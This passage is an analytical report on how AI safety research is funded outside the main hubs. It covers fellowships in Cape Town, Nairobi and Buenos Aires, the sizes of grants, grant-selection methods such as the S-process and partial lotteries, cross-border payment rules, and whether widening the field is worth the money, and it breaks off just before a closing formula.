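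This autumn, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic invited proposals on how middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with significant influence over AI, could make its development safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million in total, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. The first form should take less than an hour for an applicant who already has a project in mind. Applications closed on 23 October and Astralis expected to make final decisions within eight weeks, so there are no results yet.

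A footnote names the countries the funders have in mind: the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with blocs such as the European Union. None of these countries is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa are missing, although the funders say the list isn't fixed and they are open to good proposals from elsewhere.

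The list follows from the funders' wish to work with countries that can influence AI through chip supply chains, capital, diplomacy or capable governments, and from their belief that there is little time. On those criteria, Dutch chip-making equipment matters more than the number of people AI might harm in Nigeria. But the funders also want "a wider range of democratic countries" to shape AI, and India and Brazil are large democracies with diplomatic influence. Leaving them off even an informal list could discourage people there from applying.

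This one call offers slightly more money than Lacuna had invested across 54 countries since 2020. It also shows that regional funding doesn't always go to under-resourced regions.

### Training people in Cape Town, Nairobi and Buenos Aires

The best-documented training programme is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town, which ran for three months from January 2026. AI Safety South Africa organised it with money from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems and people can work together, and from two general safety funders, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

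Each place on the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship cost about $20,500, according to the organisers' proposal, Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025). Stipends made up 46% of that, accommodation 10%, and compute 2%, or about $410. A cloud company also donated some compute.

More than 1,000 people applied for the fellowship and ten took part. They came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The organisers wanted to bring more Africans into AI safety and to give researchers from anywhere, including those who struggle to get visas for Britain or America, a cheaper base in Cape Town than they would have in London or San Francisco.

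The fellows presented posters, and they presented several projects at a closing event for more than 80 guests. One project tested whether AI agents could represent people's opinions faithfully in a discussion. Another measured whether agents shared private information when appropriate and withheld it otherwise. A third was about the mathematics of cooperation between similar agents. None of these subjects is specific to Africa, so the fellowship is better evidence that good safety research can be done in Cape Town than that the location changes the research.

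ILINA, a programme in Kenya, focuses more on regional questions. One of the research areas listed in ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* is how African governments should regulate AI, including how to use test results and local data in policy. In a proposal on Manifund, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA sought money to pay each junior research fellow $12,000 and cover travel to conferences. It says there that it has helped Africans join leading fellowships and AI governance organisations.

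Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also recommended $294,000 for a fellowship that Cecil Abungu organised for students across English-speaking Africa. The fellowship covered effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Such grants give students a way into the field and also introduce them to the donor's priorities. A student who cared more about working conditions for Kenyan content moderators might not have found the programme relevant.

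Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina* reports that Open Philanthropy recommended $77,000 for a six-month scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires. The programme paired students with established researchers at the university, which could help with the shortage of local supervisors. AI Safety Nigeria said in Manifund's *Learn & Launch* that it relied mainly on volunteers and its founder's time, and raised little or no unrestricted money in a year. *AI Safety Nepal*, also on Manifund, asked for about $11,000 to run a five-week fellowship and three months of mentoring.

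### How different are the amounts?

The table compares these sums with a grant to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre in one of the field's main cities.

| Recipient or programme | Amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Arab Council for the Social Sciences | up to $4,000 | One eight-month research project |
| AI Safety Nepal | about $11,000 (requested) | A five-week fellowship, then mentoring |
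| ILINA | $12,000 (requested) | One fellow's stipend |
| Cape Town fellowship | $20,500 | One fellow for three months, with overheads |
| AI Safety Argentina | $77,000 | A six-month scholarship programme |
| AI Safety South Africa | $117,000 | General support |
| London Initiative for Safe AI | $1.65 million | General support |

The London grant is more than 400 times the largest Arab Council grant, but it supports a whole centre rather than a single project. A fairer comparison is between Open Philanthropy's two grants for general support, where London received 14 times as much as Cape Town. Some of that difference reflects London's higher costs and probably a larger organisation, so it doesn't prove that the donor undervalued the South African group. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) describes the recipient as a registered charity and research centre, while AI Safety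 South Africa was still building its first research fellowship.

The gap is smaller for individual researchers. BlueDot's grants average about $7,200, less than twice the Arab Council's maximum of $4,000. At the $12,000 local salary assumed earlier, $4,000 would cover four months' pay. But the Arab Council's projects last eight months and also have research costs, so its grants suit people who already have a salary, such as from a university job.

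AI Safety South Africa has also won $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund for research on testing methods. Unlike some British programmes, the fund is evidently open to researchers abroad. A small organisation can therefore raise a good deal of money by combining regional and general funding, if someone has time to write the applications.

### What would have happened anyway?

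AI Safety Nigeria called its effect "clear" because its monthly training would stop or become irregular without a grant. The training may well depend on a grant, but some participants might have entered AI safety anyway, by learning the same things online or joining another programme.

The claims about careers have the same problem. The founder of AI Safety South Africa reported helping at least ten people make major decisions to move into AI safety. Some later won competitive fellowships or published papers. But people who join a safety group are already interested in safety, and nobody has estimated how many would have changed careers without help.

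The Cape Town fellowship could provide a better test. About a hundred people applied for each place, so the organisers must have turned down many strong candidates. They could follow the best of these for a few years and compare their work with the fellows'. If both groups did equally well, the fellowship probably added little. Ten fellows are too few for a precise answer, but several years of results would start to be informative.

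The development funders already use such methods to test AI tools. Britain, IDRC and the charity Community Jameel are paying £2.75 million for experiments to find out which ones help people in Africa and Asia, and Google's charity is contributing to the wider effort. An experiment might compare farmers who use an AI adviser with similar farmers who don't. The funders have not announced any comparable experiment on their own research grants.

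Even without such comparisons, some counts are more useful than others. The Global Center on AI Governance reported more than 70 speaking engagements in 2025–26, but this only measures staff activity. Its count of 97 independent sources citing its work is more useful because it shows that other people found the work worth using. The center also planned a free online course for 200 people, and more than 1,000 registered, which is evidence of demand but doesn't show how many finished.

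### Money from the UN and the summits

The largest figures come from international announcements, which also have the widest gap between money promised and money paid. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed a voluntary global fund of up to $3 billion to help developing countries build AI capacity. Current AI, a partnership that supports AI in the public interest, launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million in initial pledges. Neither figure measures what researchers have received, because the UN's is a target and Current AI's is a total of pledges. Both initiatives also cover far more than research on AI's risks.

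Some computing power appears to have reached people. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports that, at the forum in February 2026, Italy's ambassador to Kenya spoke of 1.5 million GPU-hours "distributed" with the Italian computing centre Cineca, as well as credits from Amazon and Microsoft. The GPU-hours equal about 170 GPUs running nonstop for a year. Sunbird's speech-recognition study in Uganda needed only 20 GPU-hours, so this would be plenty for evaluations, if evaluators can get it. The ambassador didn't say how much of the time recipients had used, and the forum aimed to spread the use of AI rather than to test its safety.

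Fifteen organisations formed the Global South Network on Trustworthy AI at the India AI Impact Summit later that month. They include Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, and Masakhane's African languages hub. They plan to study local harms with the communities affected and to share what they learn. The Global Center on AI Governance, one of the founders, doesn't mention any new money in its account of the launch. A network can help its members find partners and funders, but they still need money to pay their staff.

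### The African plan

In August 2025, Segun and colleagues set out the most detailed regional agenda. The table lists its five parts and the closest development to each since then.

| Proposal | Nearest development |
|---|---|
| Policy that protects the rights of the people most at risk | The Cape Town Hub is recording AI harms to women and girls |
| An African AI Safety Institute | The Hub itself, which is a university laboratory |
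| Public education about AI | The Global Center's free online course |
| An early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages | The Hub plans risk-detection tools in several languages |
| A yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security | A Nairobi research institute plans its own annual safety conference |

A national survey of 3,095 South Africans strongly supports the need for public education. About two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. An online course is unlikely to reach most of them.

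The Hub is also far from being a continental institute. As a university laboratory, it can do research and train people, but it has no authority to test models for governments or to represent Africa in joint testing exercises. In Nairobi, the African Centre for Technology Studies has launched an AI institute that builds on AI4D's support. The institute plans to set up expert groups to assess risks and to hold the annual conference, according to Science Africa. Kenya's own government institute already takes part in international tests. A single African institute could help these efforts share costs and staff, or it could compete with them for the same few experts and donors.

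Creating an institution may be easier than equipping it to do technical work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of advanced AI. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical testing and on checking whether developers keep their commitments. An African institute without compute, access to models and engineers would probably have the same weakness. The tests in 25 languages might be a better first investment, because existing teams could use them even if governments never agreed on an institute.

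The plan has less broad support than its 25 authors suggest, because at least 14 of them worked at organisations that AI4D has funded, and another worked at IDRC. Seven were from the Global Center on AI Governance, which then received the grant to run the Hub with the University of Cape Town. The region's main funder naturally supports many of its specialists, and the plan's authors know the subject well. But they stood to benefit from more money for African AI safety, and few African researchers in the field are independent enough of AI4D to give a second opinion.

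## How can grants be designed to reach and keep more kinds of researchers?

Open calls and small, fast grants help newcomers win a first grant. Longer funding, realistic overheads and compute access that can be renewed help them stay in the field. Each of these uses some of the funder's resources, usually staff time. AI funders have rarely compared grant designs, so the best evidence on how to choose grantees comes from medicine and other sciences.

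### Finding applicants

A funder can look for grantees through its own contacts or invite anyone to apply. Coefficient Giving has been relying more on its contacts. Its staff identify a need for a new organisation, recruit a founder and help to start it, which Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, calls active grantmaking. According to Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient closed one of its open calls to free staff for this work, because it hadn't received good applications for many of the gaps it wanted to fill.

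Muehlhauser says Coefficient is short of grantmakers rather than money. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. One commenter on his post assumed that about 50 people worldwide make AI safety grants full time. Headhunting founders lets these few people create large organisations quickly, but it favours founders they can find. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says that most funding opportunities sit behind insider networks, scattered across private emails and Slack channels.

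Active grantmaking could in principle help outsiders too. *What's wrong with grantmaking* points out that judging proposals requires every applicant to be good at both designing a project and carrying it out. A skilled engineer in Dhaka who has never written a proposal might do better if a grantmaker supplied the plan, but the grantmaker would first have to know about the engineer.

Private sourcing can also draw on wider networks. The MacArthur Foundation's "genius" fellows never apply, and each gets $800,000 over five years to spend freely (Pollard, 2026, *The MacArthur Foundation's 'genius' fellows*). The foundation considers recommendations from a wide range of people and takes years to choose. An AI funder could similarly ask universities, unions and community groups in many countries to recommend people, if it could accept such a slow selection process.

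Open calls reach new people. In 2023 the European AI & Society Fund, which supports public-interest work on AI, offered grants of €30,000. Its *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* (2023) reports that the fund heard from places and groups it had never reached before, including unions of creative workers. The fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports that a later call on holding people accountable for harmful AI drew 325 proposals, 74% of them from social justice organisations rather than technology groups. Many applicants wanted to campaign or go to court, so these calls are better evidence of who applies than of the research that results.

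### What an open call costs

The grantmaking.ai round this summer was very open to applicants. It offered $5,000 to $50,000 for work on existential risks from AI and accepted individuals without a legal entity, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026). Of the 581 applications, the organisers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and the round's $1 million funded 33. Funding all 91 at the same average size would have cost nearly $2.8 million.

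If each application took four hours to write, applicants spent 2,192 hours on the 548 unsuccessful ones, more than a year of full-time work. At $30 an hour, that is about $66,000 of unpaid labour to distribute $1 million. If the three reviewers split the 438 applications that passed screening evenly and spent half an hour on each, each reviewer would have worked 73 hours.

Limited reviewing time can also hurt unfamiliar applicants. The blogger Scott Alexander's grant programme funded 42 of 654 applications last year. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that the programme turned some down because its evaluators couldn't examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable. Applicants the evaluators already know need less examination, so an open call can still favour insiders.

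The European fund learned that a small budget makes these problems worse. It had €200,000 and received 159 applications. It could fund only seven, though it thought at least three times as many deserved money. Distributing €2 million would have taken its staff about the same work. It had planned three cut-off dates but spent everything at the first, which favoured groups that heard about the call early. It also had no time to give rejected applicants detailed feedback, which newcomers probably need most.

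Software could do some of the screening. MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, tested a system based on GPT-4, a model now several years old. *The future of grant making* reports that the system was most reliable at checking basic eligibility and fit with the funder's priorities. Its explanations were weaker. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that when the AI and human reviewers both rejected an application, the humans thought at least one of the AI's listed reasons was wrong 53% of the time. They judged 63% of its written explanations good enough to send to applicants. A funder could use such drafts to give more feedback, provided a person checked them.

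### Expert panels

Funders usually choose among research proposals by expert review, which researchers have tested in other sciences. In a 2016 experiment, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned proposals to 142 researchers at a medical school. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those closest to their own expertise. A panel of leading safety researchers might also give lower scores to unusual ideas, although medicine and AI safety may differ.

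Panels are also inconsistent. In a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers scored 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with several reviewers per application. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than their scores for different applications. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the study shows that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals but doesn't show whether they can recognise bad ones.

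Hiding applicants' identities from reviewers may help grants reach more kinds of researchers. Richard Nakamura and colleagues had reviewers score 1,200 NIH applications, each with and without details that identified the applicant. Removing the details roughly halved the gap between white and Black applicants' scores, because white applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores stayed the same. Reviewers may have been giving white applicants credit for their reputations or institutions.

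The grantmaking.ai round made its reviews public. A reader commenting on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) warned that reviewers might follow the first few comments or favour recognisable names. Matt Brooks, who helped build the site, replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for that round. Funders could collect scores privately before opening the discussion, at almost no extra cost.

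### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives a budget to a person or organisation that then chooses the final recipients. Manifund argues that individual regrantors make more speculative grants than committees do, can approach people before they apply, and have time to give advice and introductions. Regranting can also be fast, and one regrantor's fund on Manifund's site aims to decide within a week.

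Regranting reaches new people only if the regrantors know them. Someone who has spent ten years in Berkeley will mostly know people from Berkeley, so a funder who gives that person a budget is still finding grantees through private contacts, just the regrantor's instead of its own. A regrantor in Nairobi or São Paulo would know different people, but would also have their own friends and conflicts of interest. No AI funder seems to have compared regrantors' choices with a panel's on the same applications.

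### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". It combines the judgements of several evaluators without making them agree:

1. The funder picks the evaluators.
2. Each evaluator estimates, for every applicant they want to support, how valuable the first dollar would be and how quickly the value falls as the applicant gets more.
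3. The evaluators investigate applicants, discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates.
4. The funder decides in a similar way how much to rely on each evaluator, which determines how much money each one directs.
5. Software distributes each evaluator's share in small amounts. Each amount goes to whichever applicant that evaluator thinks would use it best, given what the applicant has already received.
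6. The funder looks at the results and can change the final grants.

Suppose two evaluators each have $60,000 to allocate among three applicants. The value of each additional dollar falls linearly, reaching zero once an applicant has $100,000. The table compares the S-process with a method that averages the evaluators' estimates.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of first dollar, evaluator 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
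| Value of first dollar, evaluator 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Grant under the S-process | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Grant if the funder averages the estimates | $44,600 | $30,800 | $44,600 |

Evaluator 1 keeps giving to A because A's value stays above 4, B's starting value, until the whole $60,000 is spent. Evaluator 2 does the same for C. Applicant B, whom both evaluators quite like, gets nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) confirms that the process deliberately favours applicants whom at least one evaluator is excited about over those everyone finds acceptable.

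An unusual applicant therefore needs only one strong supporter. In 2024, for example, two of SFF's three groups of evaluators, the Main Track and the Freedom Track, recommended no money for the AI Objectives Institute, but the Fairness Track recommended $419,000. SFF's simulated evaluator, which averages everyone's estimates, added $119,000.

The choice of evaluators therefore matters a great deal. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Solaiman served on the Fairness Track in 2024 and 2025, joined in 2025 by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who had studied the divide between safety and ethics. A separate track protects interests that a single panel might neglect, but its share of the money can stay small. The Fairness Track accounted for 12% of the money recommended in 2024 and 13% in 2026.

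The method has drawbacks for newcomers. If evaluators draw straight lines like those in the example, an applicant who plausibly claims to need $200,000 will tend to get more than one who asks for $100,000, and experienced applicants are more likely to know this. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* praises the process but says it suits organisations better than individuals.

SFF is also slow to decide, publishing this year's recommendations 161 days after its main round closed on 22 April. In the meantime, about 40 people can make quick "Speculation Grants" for SFF, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had already received one of these grants, so in practice an outsider usually has to persuade one of the 40 first.

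Applicants also cannot easily predict how much money each group of evaluators will direct. SFF expected the Freedom Track to distribute $2 million to $4 million this year, but the track's recommendations totaled $31.2 million. SFF's chief executive acknowledged that the round had caused confusion and delays, and that some applicants whom evaluators supported did not get their grants.

Lightcone Commons is trying to make a similar process faster. Its evaluators can recommend groups that never applied, and it aims to run a round every month. Funders pay a 5% fee, and evaluators get two-fifths of it.

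### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak proposals and a random draw decides among the rest. If grantmaking.ai had drawn its 33 grants at random from the 91 endorsed applications, each application would have had a 36% chance of funding. The draw can't favour familiar names, and reviewers don't have to rank proposals they can't reliably tell apart. A lottery doesn't help applicants whom the reviewers have already rejected.

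New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its exploratory grants since 2013. When Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants, 63% of the 126 who replied thought a lottery was acceptable for those grants, but only 40% supported it for other kinds. Applicants who had won funding were more supportive than those who hadn't. The British Academy began using a lottery for small research grants in 2022 and has reported more diverse applicants and winners since then. It didn't run the old system alongside the new one, so other changes could explain some of the difference.

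Lotteries suit small grants to many similar applicants. They make less sense for a $20 million organisation, because a funder can afford to investigate it and a bad choice would cost far more than the investigation.

### Giving affected people a vote

Medical research offers the best evidence on panels that include people outside the profession. In 2012 the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American funder, had scientists score 480 applications. A second group of 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 other people with a stake in health care, such as clinicians, then scored the leading ones. Rachael Fleurence and colleagues found that only 13 of the 25 applications with the best final scores had been in the scientists' original top 25.

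Patients were not the only possible cause of that change, because the second stage also brought in new scientists and a face-to-face discussion. The groups disagreed before they met and largely agreed afterwards, which suggests that they took one another's arguments seriously. Nobody yet knew whether the mixed panel had chosen better research.

A funder of research on content moderation could give moderators votes in the same way. It would have to pay them, explain the technical parts of proposals and protect them from employers who might object. It would also have to decide who can speak for moderators. A vote at the selection stage would still give moderators more influence than the late consultation that Lin and colleagues found in "AI for good" programmes.

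SFF now asks nine outside organisations for opinions on disputed grants, but they have no power to decide. The four it has named are AI safety and policy organisations.

### Size and speed

BlueDot's average grant of about $7,200 combines two very different programmes. The table uses figures from Manifund and compares them with SFF's main round.

| Programme | Grants | Average | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
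| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 1,181 | $2,960 | 5 days |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | 95 | $59,500 | 12 days |
| SFF main round, 2026 | 115 | $549,000 | about 5 months |

Rapid Grants make up 93% of BlueDot's grants but 38% of the money. Applying takes about 15 minutes, so someone with no fundraising experience loses little by trying. A small grant is much more useful where salaries are lower. The average grant would pay a researcher earning $80,000 a year for less than two weeks, but a researcher earning $12,000 for three months.

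Quick funding decisions matter more to researchers without savings. A university can keep paying a professor while a funder decides, but an independent researcher may have to take another job. However, deciding in five days leaves little time to check an unfamiliar applicant's references, so fast funders must either accept more failed grants or rely on people they know.

Legal and financial checks are a further problem for small grants, because they cost about the same whatever the amount. Suppose checking a foreign recipient takes 15 hours at $100 an hour:

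| | $5,000 grant | $200,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checks | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Share of the grant | 30% | 0.75% |

A funder that watches its administrative costs would therefore avoid small foreign grants, even for excellent research. Checking the recipients of 40 separate $5,000 grants would cost $60,000. Giving $200,000 to a local organisation to distribute would require only one full check. If the 40 simpler local checks cost $200 each and the organisation charged an 8% fee, the total would be $25,500, or about 13% of the $200,000.

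### Paying across borders

American tax law makes some of these checks compulsory. A private foundation that gives money to a foreign organisation usually has two options:

- *Equivalency determination*: a qualified adviser concludes that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity. This takes more documents at the start, but makes repeated and unrestricted grants easier.
- *Expenditure responsibility*: the foundation investigates the recipient, signs an agreement on how it may use the money, collects reports and tells the tax authorities about the grant.

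A foundation that skips both can owe a penalty tax. Foreign government bodies are generally exempt from these requirements, so a public university may be easier to fund than a new nonprofit in the same city. Foundations also need approval of their selection process before they award fellowships or study grants to individuals. Public charities follow different rules but must still control how recipients use money abroad. All American funders must check for sanctions.

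Groups without charitable status often use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the money for them, keeps the accounts and takes a fee. In SFF's 2024 list, for example, Rethink Priorities received the grant for Apollo Research, and the charity Ashgro received those for Apart Research and Timaeus. For a group abroad, an American sponsor solves the funder's legal problem, but somebody still has to send the money overseas, and the researchers depend on an organisation they don't control.

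The recipient's country may have its own restrictions. Indian nonprofits generally need government permission to accept foreign donations, and since 2020 they haven't been allowed to pass foreign money on to other organisations, so a foreign funder can't simply appoint an Indian charity to distribute small grants, even if that works in Kenya.

African health research has used local intermediaries for longer. In 2015 the Wellcome Trust, a British health foundation, and the British government launched DELTAS Africa, a research and training programme led by African institutions. An agency within the African Academy of Sciences in Nairobi managed the grants. In 2021, after a dispute over the academy's governance, the funders moved their programmes to a new organisation, the Science for Africa Foundation. Moving decisions closer to researchers made those researchers depend on one intermediary,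 so an AI funder might be wise to use at least two.

The academy also developed Good Financial Grant Practice, a standard that lets an institution have its financial management assessed once and show the result to every funder. This would especially help small AI groups without administrative staff.

Limits on overhead can also put small organizations and foreign institutions at a disadvantage. Overhead pays for costs that several projects share, such as rent, accounting and management. The Foresight Institute caps it at 10%. NIH has long limited foreign institutions to 8% of most direct costs, while American universities have typically negotiated rates above 50%. A rich university can cover a shortfall from other income, but a three-person nonprofit may have no other income.

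Exchange rates add another risk. Suppose, as before, that a fall in the local currency makes cloud bills 50% more expensive. A team that had budgeted a quarter of a local-currency grant for those bills would be short by an eighth of the grant. If the grant had been in dollars, the team could have paid the bills and used the gain on its remaining dollars to raise salaries as local prices rose. Dollar grants are therefore safer for most AI research, as long as the team can legally hold dollars until it needs them.

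### Projects or core funding

Core funding supports a whole organisation over several years. The European AI & Society Fund says that unrestricted grants let organisations adapt their strategy to events, and that many of its grantees' successes in court took years of continuous work. Research groups need the same stability to keep an engineer or test new models as they appear.

The best comparison of grant designs comes from biology. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for several years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH project grants, which have shorter cycles and closer review. The Howard Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and explored more new subjects. They also received more money, and the institute had picked them for their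 promise, so duration may not explain the whole difference. Both groups were already leading scientists, so the study is a weak guide to funding beginners.

Giving some teams core funding can leave newcomers without a grant. The $1 million that grantmaking.ai spread across 33 projects would support only three teams for three years at $100,000 a year each. A funder can combine the two approaches by making many small first grants and then offering the best recipients longer support. BlueDot already introduces some of its grantees to larger funders.

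SFF's 2024 grants were nearly all for general support, but one round of flexible money doesn't guarantee another. A funder that promises several years of funding should ideally set the money aside at the start, especially if its wealth depends on AI shares. One contributor to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reported that Claude's estimate of the chance of a drastic fall in the leading AI companies' valuations within two years was 10%. The contributor's own guess would have been higher.

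Experience in African health research also supports long funding commitments. From 2012 to 2022, NIH and the Wellcome Trust funded H3Africa, a network of African-led genetics projects. It paid for training, data systems and biobanks, which store samples, as well as individual studies. In 2020, researchers in the network reported more than three million previously unknown genetic variants. But the funding ended after ten years, and a biobank needs staff and electricity for as long as it keeps samples.

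### Compute that doesn't run out

One-off credits suit a single experiment better than continuing tests. Repeating the earlier $3,825 local-language test every three months would cost $15,300 a year. A one-off award of $10,000 in credits would cover two rounds and part of a third, and the credits might expire before they are used.

A shared national computing system could give researchers steadier access. The United States is developing the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), whose pilot combines public computing with resources that companies and others contribute. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) describes what AI researchers wanted from such a system and why many avoided the existing ones.

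To use national computing systems, researchers usually had to write a competitive proposal that predicted their results, which is difficult in exploratory work. They then waited in queues that could make them miss a conference deadline. Moving software from a laboratory's own machines to a national system also took a lot of learning, and universities with only one or two AI specialists often had nobody to teach researchers how. Many academic projects need only small or medium amounts of computing, so the effort of applying can outweigh the benefit.

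A shared scheme for poorer regions could avoid some of this by giving every eligible group a modest allowance without a full proposal and holding competitions only for large amounts. It would also need staff to help users. Computing time alone won't provide access to closed commercial models, so evaluators would need a separate budget or agreement for that. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, office space and compute through one application and lets applicants choose what they need. It is a useful template, although its main hubs are in San Francisco and Berlin.

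### A sample grant

The illustrative budget below would fund a three-person team in a lower-cost country for two years to test five commercial models in a local language every three months. The prices and the $12,000 salary come from the earlier examples, and the other amounts are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Two-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | One lead at $18,000 a year, two researchers at $12,000 | $84,000 |
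| Employment taxes and health insurance | 15% of salaries | $12,600 |
| Model use | Eight rounds of tests at $3,825 | $30,600 |
| Fluent speakers to check answers | 1,000 hours at $10 | $10,000 |
| Laptops, backup power and internet | | $8,000 |
| Conferences and visas | Four trips at $2,250 | $9,000 |
| Ethics review and accounts | | $4,000 |
| **Direct costs** | | **$158,200** |
| Overhead for the host institution | 15% of direct costs | $23,730 |
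| Reserve for price and currency changes | 10% of direct costs | $15,820 |
| **Total** | | **$197,750** |

Salaries and benefits take up almost half of the total, and model use about 15%. A grant of only credits would leave most of the team's costs unpaid. If the funder capped overhead at 10%, the host would lose $7,910, or nearly eight months of a researcher's salary.

Each round produces 150,000 answers. With 125 hours per round and two minutes per answer, the speakers could check 3,750 of them, or 2.5%. An automated judge would have to score the rest, and the team would use the human sample to estimate how often the judge was wrong.

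The funder should pay in dollars and in advance, because a small team can't cover six months of salaries while it waits for reimbursement. It should also decide on renewal by the eighteenth month. If the team didn't find out until the final week, its researchers would already have started looking for other jobs.

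## Is widening the field a good use of limited safety money?

The $197,750 in the sample grant would pay an established researcher $80,000 a year for almost two and a half years. For a funder who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe, wider funding compares well with that option when it pays people who already have research skills and cost little to employ, or who study problems that nobody else will. It is a weaker choice when it trains beginners to work on problems that established laboratories already cover, especially if powerful AI arrives within a few years.

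### Will new researchers be ready in time?

Many safety funders expect transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, to arrive quite soon. The head of AI and biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it could come within the next few years. A student who joins a fellowship in Nairobi next year might need two more years to become a useful independent researcher. By then, AI systems might do most of the work the student had trained for.

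Results that come late may also be worth less. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, better models and safety research. Safety knowledge lowers the danger at every later date, so the laboratory should do more of its safety work early. In a scenario that assumes full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety on this schedule cuts the chance to 51%. The model covers one company's compute rather than grants, but the point about timing also applies to a slow programme for training researchers.

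Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, though, and Coefficient Giving itself plans for several possible timelines. Wider funding also doesn't have to involve training people. The fluent speakers who scored health advice in Hausa already had the skill the study needed, and a funder in a hurry could pay for more work like theirs. Astralis Foundation treats short timelines as a reason to fund work on more countries now, before those countries lose their chance to influence AI. But that argument is mainly about policy, and the countries it names are rich.

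### Who will teach them?

MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* At that ratio, a cohort of 1,000 would need more than 800 mentors. Experienced safety researchers are scarce and mostly work in a few places, such as London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Mentoring beginners also takes time away from their own research.

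The ratio describes one intensive programme, and others could manage with fewer mentors. Some supervisors could also come from outside AI safety. A student researching AI-assisted fraud in Kenya might learn more from a bank investigator in Nairobi than from someone in Berkeley who studies the internal workings of models. Most countries have epidemiologists, labour lawyers and survey researchers who could supervise social-impact work. They would be less help to students doing technical safety research, so the shortage of mentors is a stronger objection to expanding that work.

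### Will they stay?

A programme could place all its graduates in good jobs without adding any researchers to its own region, because they could all leave for better-paid work abroad. A researcher who earns $12,000 a year at home could earn $80,000 in another country. The growth in safety funding may make leaving more attractive, because Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. Large developers can pay even more.

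Whether it is a failure when trainees leave depends on the funder's aim. Someone who moves from Lagos to a developer's London office to study deceptive models is still doing safety research, but a funder who wanted more researchers in Lagos, or more researchers independent of developers, has lost one. Longer grants and better local pay would persuade some people to stay but make each researcher more expensive. Funders would need to follow trainees for several years to find out how many leave.

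### What else could the money buy?

Some grants may be worth far more than others, in which case spreading money around means giving up the best ones. Coefficient Giving expects to turn down good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. Across all its causes, it aims for each dollar to help people over 2,000 times as much as giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. (80,000 Hours gives careers advice, and Coefficient is its main funder.)

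Safety grantmakers rarely calculate the return on a grant. 80,000 Hours reports that they mostly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. These methods probably work best for judging applicants who resemble earlier grantees, so a grantmaker may rate a team in Dhaka poorly partly because they know little about Dhaka.

80,000 Hours also warns about adverse selection, which means that a proposal may lack funding because other funders looked at it and found it weak. That is a good reason for caution in London, but a weaker one in places where funders seldom look.

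Widening the field doesn't always conflict with funding high-priority work, either. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a post from Coefficient, lists policy work in "important but currently neglected countries" among the gaps for which funders receive few promising applications.

### A simple calculation

These objections can go into one formula:

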